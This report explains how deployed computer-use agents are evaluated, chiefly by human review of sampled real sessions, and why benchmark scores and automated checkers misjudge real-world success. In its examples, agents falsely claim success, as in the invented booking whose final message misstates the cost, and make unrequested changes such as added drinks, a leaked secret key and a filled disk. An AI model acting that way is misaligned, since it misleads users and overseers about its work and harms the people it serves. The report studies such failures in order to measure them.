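# Human review of real sessions as the test of computer-use agents in deployment

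## What does it mean to evaluate a computer-use agent on real use?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a person's requests by operating a graphical interface or a browser as a person would, through the screen, pointer and keyboard. To move a dentist's appointment or copy figures from a web page into a spreadsheet, it opens the pages, clicks the buttons and fills in the fields. *Work Agents* (2026) lists browsers, desktop applications and whole operating systems among the places where such agents work. Much software has no complete programming interface for an AI system to call, but an agent that works through the screen can use it without anyone building a special connection. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives this as the main attraction of the approach.

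Evaluating a computer-use agent on real use means measuring how often it does what its users ask, on the requests they actually make. Benchmarks measure something similar, but on tasks that researchers chose in advance. The direct method is to have people read and judge a sample of real sessions, each consisting of one user request and everything the agent did in response.

### Trajectories, and the rate to estimate

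OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind the company's early agent Operator, describes the model as working in a loop. The model receives a screenshot, reasons about the next step from the current and earlier screenshots and actions, then clicks, scrolls or types. The loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs input from the user.

Each turn of the loop leaves behind an action and a new screenshot, and these make up the record that a reviewer later reads. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write the user's request as g and the record of the run as

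(s0, a1, s1, a2, ..., aT, sT)

where s0 is the screen at the start, a1 the first action, s1 the screen after that action, and T the number of actions. The request, this sequence and the agent's final message to the user together form the trajectory. T can be a handful for a short form and several hundred for a job with many stages; a run that Rosset and colleagues give as typical of their logs has 47 screenshots. The record has limits. It holds what appeared on the screen, so an email that arrives an hour later to cancel an order leaves no trace in it.

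The deployment distribution, D for short, is the mix of requests, users, software and starting conditions that the agent meets in real use. It includes how users word their requests. OpenAI tested its model with two prompts for the same job, finding a 150-person concert venue in London for at most £90 an hour. The model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with a prompt that spelled out the closing time and pointed to the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 with a looser prompt. Ten attempts per prompt are too few to estimate the gap precisely, but if the effect is real, an agent's success rate can fall simply because its new users write less carefully than its first ones. The same prompt also succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so results depend on chance variation in the agent's behavior as well as in the mix of requests.

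Now let Y be 1 for a session in which the agent in fact fulfilled the user's request, and 0 otherwise. The deployment success rate is the average of Y over sessions from D:

θ = E[Y]

If an agent handled 50,000 sessions last month and fulfilled the request in 38,000 of them, θ for that month was 0.76. This value is specific to that version of the agent, those users and that month, and it can change if one popular shopping site redesigns its checkout page.

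θ alone would mislead a company deciding whether to release an agent, because it counts a search that came back empty and a deleted mailbox as the same failure. At least three other rates matter.

- **The rate of side effects.** A side effect is a material change that the agent made and the user did not ask for. In one trajectory that Rosset and colleagues describe, the task was to compare two shops' delivery terms for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart.
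- **The rate of false claims of success.** Here the agent reports that it has done the job and it has not. The denominator needs care. Suppose an agent reports success in 80 of 100 sessions and is right in 70. False claims then make up 10% of all sessions but 12.5% of the sessions that end in "done", and the second figure is the one that concerns a user who has just read that word.
- **The rate of severe harm.** The deployer has to decide what counts: money sent to the wrong person, say, or a file that nobody can recover.

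OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports an early attempt to measure mistakes of this kind. The company ran the model, without its safeguards, on 100 prompts and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases, and estimated that this reduced the risk by about 90%. But the 100 prompts resembled what the company expected people to ask for, so they were a forecast of D, made before there were any sessions to sample.

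### One request, from the user's words to the verdict

An invented example illustrates the whole method. On a Tuesday, a user types the request g: "Book us a table for four this Friday at 7:30, somewhere Italian near the office, no more than $40 a head."

The agent starts on the home page of a restaurant booking site (screenshot s0). It enters the date, time and party size, filters for Italian food and moderate prices, and opens the page of a trattoria two streets from the office. Screenshot s13 shows main courses between $24 and $32. Lower on the same screen, in small type, is a notice that the kitchen serves only a set menu on Friday and Saturday evenings, at $55 a person. The agent clicks the 7:30 slot. On the booking form it ticks an offer of welcome drinks for the table, at $36, and confirms. The last screenshot, after 23 actions, shows a reservation for four, with drinks. The agent's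 final message reads: "Your table for four is booked for Friday at 7:30, within your $40 limit."

At the end of the week, the company draws 200 of its 9,000 sessions at random, including this one. A reviewer, a person who reads a trajectory and gives a verdict on it, first notes what the request requires. She then goes through the 24 screenshots, finds the line about the set menu, and checks the final message against what the screens showed.

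She first gives the outcome verdict, a yes or no on whether the agent achieved the user's goal. Rosset and colleagues phrase the question as "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" The table is booked for the right hour and number of people, but she answers no because it will cost $64 a head with the drinks.

The reviewer next gives a process score, which grades how well the agent acted, leaving aside obstacles it could not control. Rosset and colleagues divide the points earned by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply to the case. The reviewer gives 3 points out of 3 for finding a suitable place with a free table, 1 out of 4 for the price (the agent used the filter but missed the notice) and 3 out of 3 for completing the booking. She takes one point off for the drinks, which leaves 6 out of 10.

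She also records a side effect and a false claim of success. She does not record severe harm, since the restaurant accepts cancellations until Friday noon. Her colleagues do the same for the other 199 sessions, and the company adds up the sheets:

| | This session | The sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome verdict | no | 148 yes (74%) |
| Process score | 0.6 | 0.82 on average |
| Side effect | yes | 9 sessions (4.5%) |
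| False claim of success | yes | 31 sessions (15.5%) |
| Severe harm | no | none |

The estimate of θ is the average of the outcome verdicts, 148/200 or 0.74. The zero in the last row does little to rule out rare harms, because a harm that occurs in one session in 10,000 has only about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 200.

Small changes to the story would change the verdicts. If every Italian restaurant nearby had been full at 7:30 and the agent had reported this, it could get a perfect process score and still fail on outcome, because the user has no table. If the user had mentioned one booking site and the agent had used another, Rosset and colleagues would normally pass it, reasoning that the user mainly wanted a table. An agent that stopped one click before confirming would fail because the user asked it to book, but stopping there would have been correct if the user had only asked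 what was available.

Some requests are ambiguous. The user knows whether $40 a head includes wine, but the reviewer has to guess what most people would mean, so a second reviewer often reads the same trajectory. Rosset and colleagues had two people label each of 106 trajectories, with a third to break ties, although the trajectories came from a benchmark rather than users' sessions.

### Why people, and why a sample

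When no program can decide whether a request succeeded, the most direct way to estimate θ is to have people read a sample of real sessions. The rest of this report examines that claim. The estimate is direct in the sense that it depends on only two assumptions, that the sample resembles the deployment distribution and that the reviewers' verdicts are mostly right. Either assumption can be false, but other methods require further ones, such as that a language model errs in the same places as a person, or that users who leave a rating resemble those who do not.

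The condition about programs matters too. *Work Agents* describes OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, where each task comes with a script that inspects the resulting files and application states. Paying people to read screenshots makes little sense for facts that such a script can settle. Nobody had written a script for the Friday dinner request, because nobody knew of it until the user typed it.

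This kind of evaluation is "deployment-grade" in the sense that it provides evidence good enough to base a release decision on. The term does not refer to an established standard with a required sample size, a training course for reviewers or a pass mark, so two companies could use it for quite different amounts of work.

### How teams evaluate the agents they have deployed

There is little evidence on current practice because companies seldom publish how they check their own products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides some, from interviews and an online survey conducted between April and November 2025. The interviews covered 20 teams with agents in production or in a late pilot. The survey drew 306 valid responses from people who build agents, and the paper bases its main results on the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use.

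They report that 74% of deployed agents rely on human evaluation. Among respondents, 52% reported model-based evaluation, which includes automated judges (language models that assess an agent's output or trajectory), and 42% reported rule-based checks. These categories overlap, and 39% reported both human and model-based evaluation.

Only 31 respondents answered the question, so 74% is 23 people and 39% is 12. Even if the 31 were a random sample of all deployed agents, a standard 95% interval around the 74% would run from roughly 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks and through events for agent developers. They warn against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence.

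The wording of the question matters more. Respondents were asked to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output, and the human category covered expert review, manual checking of citations, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). A tick shows that a team uses a method, but not that the team depends on it "primarily", as the paper's abstract states, and certainly not that anyone reads a random sample of real sessions. In some of the interviewed teams, the human check is an engineer approving each suggested action before it takes effect. This is a safeguard, but it doesn't produce a success rate unless somebody keeps count.

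The interviews describe practices closer to this method. Two teams, one automating insurance claims and the other assisting cloud engineers, have a language model score its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random share of the high-confidence ones. The random share makes the reviews informative about the agent as a whole, because without it the teams would never learn how often the model was confident and wrong. All the interviewed teams that used an automated judge also used human review, but in the survey, only 12 of the roughly 16 respondents who used model-based methods also reported human evaluation.

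Pan and colleagues say teams rely on people because real work is hard to check. Teams that build coding agents can compile the code and run its tests. The insurance team had no such check and learned of errors through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams used no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users.

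The survey covers agents of every kind and does not treat computer-use agents as a separate group. Its cases range from human resources and voice services to chemical data and database queries, and none of the short descriptions mentions an agent that operates a screen. The systems also tend to work in short stretches, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a person has to step in. The agent that booked the trattoria took 23 actions without a pause, and the decisive line of small print appeared midway through. The survey therefore supports the conclusion that teams with agents in production commonly keep people in the evaluation, but it gives no figure for how many operators of computer-use agents read their users' sessions.

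## Why do benchmark scores not give the success rate in real use?

A benchmark score is the share of tasks on a fixed list that an agent completes, while the deployment success rate θ is the share of real sessions in which it succeeds. Scores depend heavily on who wrote the list and for what purpose, and they can differ widely even between two benchmarks from the same research group. OSWorld-Verified is the current version of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (2026) completes 86.0% of its tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. On the group's newer benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reports 36.1% for the same model in a table quoted by the software company Vellum. Both numbers can be right because the two benchmarks test different work.

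Real use differs from a benchmark in its mix of tasks and their starting conditions. A user may also need the same job done every week, but many published scores come from a single run per task.

### Reweighting a score to a different mix

Suppose an agent completes 90% of the tasks that stay within one application and 40% of those that move between several. If 70% of users' requests stay within one application, its success rate is

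0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75

If only 30% do, the rate is

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.55

The agent is the same in both cases. If a company with the second mix relied on a benchmark with the first, it would overestimate the agent's success rate by 20 points.

With K types of request, the general form is

θ = w1p1 + w2p2 + ... + wKpK

where w1 is the share of real requests that belong to type 1 and p1 is the agent's success rate on them. A company can find the shares by sorting a sample of its users' requests, which is much quicker than judging whether the agent fulfilled them. It can then take the success rates from a benchmark. This works if the benchmark contains every type of request that users send and if, within each type, its tasks are as hard for the agent as the users' own.

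When the benchmark lacks a type of request, the calculation can give only a range for the overall success rate θ. Suppose 20% of requests require the agent to negotiate with a hotel through a chat window, and the benchmark has no such tasks. If the agent succeeds on 75% of the other requests, these contribute 0.60 to θ, which can then be anywhere between 0.60 and 0.80, however many times the benchmark is run.

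Differences within a task type are harder to notice. "Edit a spreadsheet" covers both a clean table of ten rows and a workbook with eleven linked sheets and protected cells. If users' single-application tasks are mostly like the workbook, and the agent completes 70% of them instead of 90%, the estimate for the 70/30 mix falls from 75% to 61%. Using narrower types reduces this error but leaves fewer tasks in each. Dividing 361 tasks into 36 types gives about ten per type, and ten runs are enough to estimate a success rate only to within about 30 percentage points.

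Success may also depend on a difference between tasks that nobody thought to sort by. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* describes an example from MacAgentBench, a benchmark of 676 tasks on Apple computers. The testers ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside OpenClaw, a software framework with ready-made recipes for common chores. It solved 89.4% of the tasks that had a recipe, while a plain agent working from screenshots solved 55.9% of them. On tasks without a recipe, the framework's advantage disappeared, and most models did worse with it than without it. A company that sorted its requests by application would miss this difference between tasks with and without recipes.

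### What the tasks in OSWorld are

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, reviewed each of OSWorld's 361 tasks. In each task, the agent gets an instruction and a virtual computer running Ubuntu Linux. Epoch found the tasks realistic but small, usually a fragment of a larger job, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. The median task needs six actions, and only 12% need more than 20, according to a count that Epoch cites. About a third involve several applications. The software is mostly free and open-source, such as LibreOffice, though far more people use Windows and Microsoft Office.

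Nearly half of the tasks also require little clicking. An agent can complete about 15% of them by typing commands in a terminal, and in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with a Python script. The checking script accepts these solutions, so an agent's score can rise because it has become better at writing code. That improvement would benefit a company whose agent is allowed to run scripts on a user's machine, but much less so if the agent has only a browser.

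Many instructions are ambiguous too, and the two Epoch reviewers sometimes disagreed about them. One task is to align "the first textbox" on three slides, and the reviewers disagreed about whether it was clear if this meant moving the text within its box or moving the box itself. Real users also write such instructions, but the script accepts only one reading, and a user may have meant the other.

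Scores are hard to compare over time because the tasks have changed. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, announced a major revision in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). According to Epoch, the revision altered most instructions and checkers, and the group had changed a further 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch's review. Scores go up when a correction makes an impossible task possible, even if the agents have not improved. About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites, which can change at any time. Epoch found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so some verdicts are wrong. If the error rate is still that high, the top score on Yutori's list, 90.2%, leaves little room for real differences between the best agents.

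### Short tasks and long workflows

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0*. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for a task in the original. In one workflow, the agent has to submit an expense claim using the company's guidelines, receipts from an email account, charges from a banking site, and the employee's details from an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim, and it also has to ask the user about one inconsistency in the documents.

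The workflows have an average of 27 checkpoints. According to Epoch AI's notes on the benchmark, strict scoring counts a task as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The strict score is closer to an outcome verdict, because a user does not want an expense claim with the wrong amount.

At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the workflows, but it scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The table compares it with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose OSWorld-Verified score comes from R&D World (2026).

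| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, strict | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 36.1% | 72.9% |

The OSWorld 2.0 scores in the first two rows come from the benchmark team's runs in June, and those in the last row come from Anthropic's run on a revised set of tasks from August.

Task length explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models plotted completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But even 24% is far below what such models score on two-minute tasks, so length can't be the only cause. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents that lost track of a constraint, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, or did not check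 their work. Agents have little opportunity to make these mistakes in a two-minute task.

Scores have since risen quickly. Vellum quotes Anthropic's figures for the August tasks as 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 39.6% for Claude Opus 5 under strict scoring. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of published results, notes that Anthropic modified tasks and grading for the Fable 5.1 run. It also lists a run of Opus 5 by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, with a strict score of 31.4%. The eight-point difference between the two Opus 5 scores presumably comes from the version of the tasks, the grading and the settings. OpenAI gives 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but Steel.dev lists this as a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the strict scores.

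OSWorld 2.0 may be a better guide than its predecessor for a company whose users delegate an afternoon's work, but it is not a sample of real users' requests. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, after studying the software and looking for ideas in tutorials, online discussions and their own jobs. They kept only long tasks. If nine in ten of a company's requests resembled OSWorld's and one in ten resembled OSWorld 2.0's, weighting the two scores accordingly would give Claude Fable 5 a success rate of 81%, but nobody has checked whether real requests resemble either benchmark's tasks.

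### Tasks that people bring themselves

In April 2025, *An Illusion of Progress?*, by Xue, Qi and colleagues, gave an early warning that benchmark scores depend on the mix of tasks. It introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and people judged the results. OpenAI's Operator came first with about 61%, although OpenAI had reported 87% for its underlying model on WebVoyager, an older web benchmark. Those agents are now long out of date, but the comparison showed that a score near 90% on one set of websites could fall by a quarter or more on a wider one. Researchers still chose the tasks in the wider set, so its scores may also differ from the success rate in real use.

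*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where people test agents on tasks they choose themselves. A user selects Windows or Ubuntu, then starts from one of more than 600 ready-made desktop states or uploads her own files and opens her own web pages. After she types a task, two randomly chosen, unnamed agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual machines. She watches both recordings side by side, marks each result as correct, partially correct or wrong, and chooses the better agent or declares a tie. The site reveals the agents' names only after she has voted. Unlike a reviewer, she does not have to guess what the task meant, because she wrote it.

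The team collected 3,418 votes, 1,773 from members of the public and 1,645 from people it paid through Prolific, a recruitment service. It removed duplicates, questions that did not need a computer, sessions with technical faults and tasks that the agents could not do on the platform. It also dropped agents that got fewer than 10% of their first 100 tasks right. This left 2,201 votes on 12 agents.

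To turn the votes into a ranking, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. It gives each agent a strength β, and the probability that a participant prefers agent A to agent B is

exp(βA) / (exp(βA) + exp(βB))

The team fitted the strengths to all the votes at once and converted them to the Elo scale used in chess. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 103 points above Operator, which means participants should prefer it about 64% of the time.

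| Agent | Elo | Votes | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 266 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 504 | 15.9% |
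| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 432 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

The last column comes closest here to a deployment success rate. The Elo score doesn't measure success rate, since an agent can win by failing less badly than its opponent. Participants cared most about correctness, but they sometimes preferred an agent that failed after making sensible progress. They also preferred one or two clarifying questions to none or many.

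Wang and colleagues report striking reversals between rankings in the arena and on established benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second in the arena but third on OSWorld, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 ranked above it on all three benchmarks but below it in the arena. "Striking" may be too strong, because the comparison covers only five agents and those at the top and bottom kept their places. Claude Sonnet 4 was first in the arena and on OSWorld, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was last in every ranking.

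CoAct-1 provides better evidence. It writes code and calls other programs as well as clicking, and its reported score on OSWorld-Verified was 60.1%, the best at the time. Participants in the arena marked 41.8% of its attempts correct. With 110 votes, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The agent performed competitively on technical tasks such as debugging. On everyday tasks, it often used a tool where clicking would have worked, and the resulting errors did not show on the screen. This explanation fits Epoch's finding that scripts can do much of the work in OSWorld's tasks. Part of the drop may have other causes, since the arena relied on people to judge the results and OSWorld used scripts.

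The team also tested the effect of the task mix. It had a language model sort a sample of 1,000 of the participants' tasks by whether they resembled tasks in OSWorld, and only 207 did. After checking the sorting by hand, the team ranked the agents separately on each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led both rankings, but UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the OSWorld-like tasks. Reweighting could achieve little here because most of the tasks were unlike OSWorld's. If an agent completed 80% of the OSWorld-like tasks and nothing was known about the rest, its overall success rate could be anything from 17% to 96%. That range is the worst case, because an agent that can handle one kind of task can usually handle some others, but the benchmark does not measure how many.

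Even the arena does not closely match real use. Its agents date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would do much better. Every participant had to supply a task, and about a third of the retained votes (682) came from paid participants, according to an appendix. Someone who needs a task to qualify for payment may invent one that she would never give an agent, even if the instructions ask for something she cares about. The filter removed tasks that required an online account or a payment, which excludes the dentist's appointment and most shopping. Runs stopped after 50 actions. Participants also did not have to rely on the results, so someone could mark a presentation "correct" without having to give it. The arena is good evidence that the choice of tasks changes scores and rankings, but 52% is not an estimate of any product's θ.

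### Cleaner starting conditions

Two users can type the same request and give the agent different jobs. One may be logged in with the right file open, while the other has an expired password and an update window covering half the screen. Benchmarks tend to resemble the first case. *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own copies of 31 websites so that pages do not change between tests and bot defenses do not stop the agent. This makes the results reproducible, but users' agents do encounter changed pages and bot defenses. To restore some of the disorder, the benchmark includes ten tasks in which messages arrive during the run.

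Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues measured one small part of this effect in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). They ran agents on OSWorld three times under the usual conditions, then replaced two of the three runs with runs on a screen that looked different but worked the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's declines were smaller and could have been chance, and the open model Kimi 2.5 was hardly affected. The changes were cosmetic, so an expired login or a missing file could easily matter more.

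Wording had a larger effect in the same study. The researchers rewrote OSWorld's instructions to spell out what the checking script required, and GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained about three points and Kimi about five. Because the researchers based the new wording on the scripts, part of the gain must come from telling the agents which of several reasonable readings the script would accept. Users do not write instructions with a script in mind. The tasks in Computer Agent Arena averaged about 17 words. They were shorter than tasks in the benchmarks Wang and colleagues compared them with, and more often lacked a single right answer.

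### One run per task

A score from one run per task is a fair estimate of an agent's average success on those tasks, but it does not show whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents both score 60%. The first always completes the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, while the second has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If each task has to be done four times, the first agent succeeds every time on 60% of tasks, and the second on about 13% (0.6⁴). Users can soon learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

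Repeated runs tell the two apart. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use a measure called Pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent solves a task in c of n runs, that task contributes

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. A task solved in seven of ten runs contributes 35/120, or 0.29, for k = 3. With k = 1 the measure is the ordinary average success rate. The more widely reported Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs, which suits a setting where someone can pick out the good attempt and discard the others.

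An agent can solve many more tasks at least once in several tries than it solves every time. Agent S3, an agent framework running GPT-5, solved about 78% of OSWorld's tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Help Net Security reports that the best setup on MacAgentBench solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries and 58.6% all four times, so the result varied between tries for more than a quarter of the tasks. MacAgentBench's 676 tasks are variants of 169 originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 676 unrelated tasks would.

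These agents fall between the two imaginary ones. In the reliability study, GPT-5 averaged 57.6% over three runs per task. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 19% of them all three times, but it solved 45.4%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which is better for users than failures scattered at random. Still, the share of tasks it solved every time was 12 points below its average.

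Switching off the randomness in how a model chooses its words did not make three smaller models fully consistent. Two solved more tasks consistently than before and one solved fewer, but all three still failed on repeated runs of some tasks they had solved.

The deployment success rate θ already includes chance failures, because each real session is one attempt. But θ is an average, and an operator that sells an agent for recurring work, such as filing the same report each month, needs to know how often the whole series succeeds. A random sample of 200 sessions will seldom contain the same job twice, so it is easier to measure this by running a job repeatedly on a test machine, which benchmarks are well suited to do.

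Some published scores are also the best of several runs. According to Steel.dev, Google's 69.2% partial score on OSWorld 2.0 for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three. The best run tends to score higher than the average of the three, while a user gets the result of a single run.

### What benchmarks are still good for

Benchmarks are still useful for purposes such as comparing agents, which do not require an exact estimate of the success rate in real use. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lists results that the team produced itself with the same settings for every model, so no agent scores higher because its developer allowed it more time. Two companies' deployment success rates cannot be compared in this way because their users ask for different things. The agent that does better on a benchmark may not be better for a particular company, as UI-TARS-1.5 shows, but a large lead is informative. For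 example, the general-purpose models at the bottom of the arena's ranking were unlikely to be the best choice for anyone.

Regression testing, which checks that a new version has not lost abilities that the old one had, benefits even more from fixed tasks. Suppose a company runs both versions on the same 361 tasks and the new one solves 30 that the old one failed but fails 12 that the old one solved. McNemar's test, which the reliability study also uses, considers only these changes:

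(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7

If the versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The 12 losses also give the engineers specific failures to investigate. Results from two weeks of real sessions can't be paired this way, because users sent different requests each week. To make the paired comparison, the company has to keep its own frozen copy of the tasks, because OSWorld's tasks have changed often.

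Benchmarks also let a company see dangerous mistakes before they harm users. In the safety checks of *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site with a secret access key still in one of its files. Another noticed that the machine had about 398 megabytes of free disk space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, filling the disk. On a virtual machine, these errors harm no one. A company that waited to find them in a sample of real sessions would be testing on its customers, because it would have to release the agent before knowing whether it was fit for use.

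## Why can a program not simply score real sessions?

A program can score a session only if somebody has specified what counts as a correct result. On a benchmark, the task's author does this in advance. Users make real requests without a specification, and writing one afterwards usually takes longer than reading the session. The main exceptions are deployments where an agent repeats the same office job in a system that the company can query.

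### How an end-state checker works

An end-state checker is a program that decides success by inspecting files, databases or settings after the run. Its author chooses the task, prepares the starting state and knows which results to accept, so the code only has to compare. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, write a task as

τ = (x, e, c)

where x is the instruction, e the procedure that sets up the computer, and c a list of conditions that a program can test. Their collection has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with about seven conditions per task.

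One task uses Zotero, a reference manager. The agent has to create a collection called Papers, one called Vision inside it, and one called Object Detection inside Vision. The checker reads Zotero's database and tests five conditions, which are that the three collections exist and that Vision and Object Detection each have the right parent. An agent that put Object Detection directly under Papers would get a partial score of 4/5 but fail the task under strict scoring.

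Stored data can reveal failures that a reviewer with only screenshots could easily miss. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives three examples of work that looks correct on every screen but fails the checking script: a spreadsheet formula that the agent typed but did not save, an edited image that it never exported, and a browser bookmark that did not persist.

### What a real session lacks

The most basic obstacle is that no checker exists for a one-off request. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the roaming charges in her old phone bills and send the total to her accountant. A language model can draft a checker, but the draft needs correcting. For the benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), Claude Code drafted a checker for each task, using a library of checking functions and an example script. The first version always contained mistakes or missed steps, so one person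 debugged it against a known correct result and another reviewed it. To produce a correct result for the phone bills, somebody would have to do the whole job. This effort is worthwhile on a benchmark because the checker scores many runs, but here it would score only one session.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tried to automate the work with a system that writes checkers without seeing a correct solution. The checkers' agreement with the benchmarks' own verdicts was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, where agents work from a command line. On Terminal-Bench, the checkers accepted just 45% of the reference solutions. These tests used GLM-5.2, and a stronger model might do better. But the system had advantages that a real session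 would not offer, including the full starting state and, on τ²-bench, the task author's statement of what each task was meant to test.

Real requests are also underspecified. In one OSWorld task, the user wants to see rental cars available at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month". Epoch AI found that the checker requires noon for both pickup and return, although the request mentions no time. *OSWorld 2.0* tightened the instruction or removed the task when it could not make a checker accept all the valid results, but a company cannot reword a request that a user has already made.

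The result is often stored in a third party's system. A dinner reservation, for example, is in the restaurant's booking system, which the agent's operator normally has no permission to query. OSWorld 2.0 avoids this problem because its checkers can read the data behind its own copies of websites. But a program may score a session wrongly even with access to the right database. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes a checker from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the business workflow platform ServiceNow. The checker relies on an identifier saved in the browser when the agent submits a form. When it was run outside that browser session, it reported a failure even though the record was in the database.

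Many requests have several acceptable results. Hundreds of products would do as a birthday present under $30 for a nine-year-old who likes space, and nobody can list them all. A checker can fail even when there is only one right answer. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The agent answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, but the checker accepted only the bare name. More flexible text matching would fix this error, but it would not help a checker score the choice of a birthday present.

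Finally, nobody can list every possible side effect in advance. An agent that unsubscribes a user from a shop's newsletter might also delete her saved delivery address, and a checker that looks only at the subscription would pass the session. A stricter design forbids every change that the task does not call for. WorkArena does this on its forms, with a script that flags a change to any field outside the expected ones. This is practical for a single form, but on a user's own computer, incoming mail, browser history and software updates change many files during a session. Comparing the disk before and after would not show which changes the agent caused or which the user would mind.

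### Errors on prepared tasks

Checkers make mistakes even when the people who write them control the task and the starting state. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labeled all of them from the screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then labeled 104, including every one the models disagreed on.

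The audit found 23 wrong verdicts (15.3%, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected the result. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Successes rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
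|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. WorkArena had no recorded errors, but its true error rate could still be about 12%. The total also depends on who judges. On the 104 trajectories that people reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one of the language models to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. These trajectories included the most disputed cases, so the judges probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

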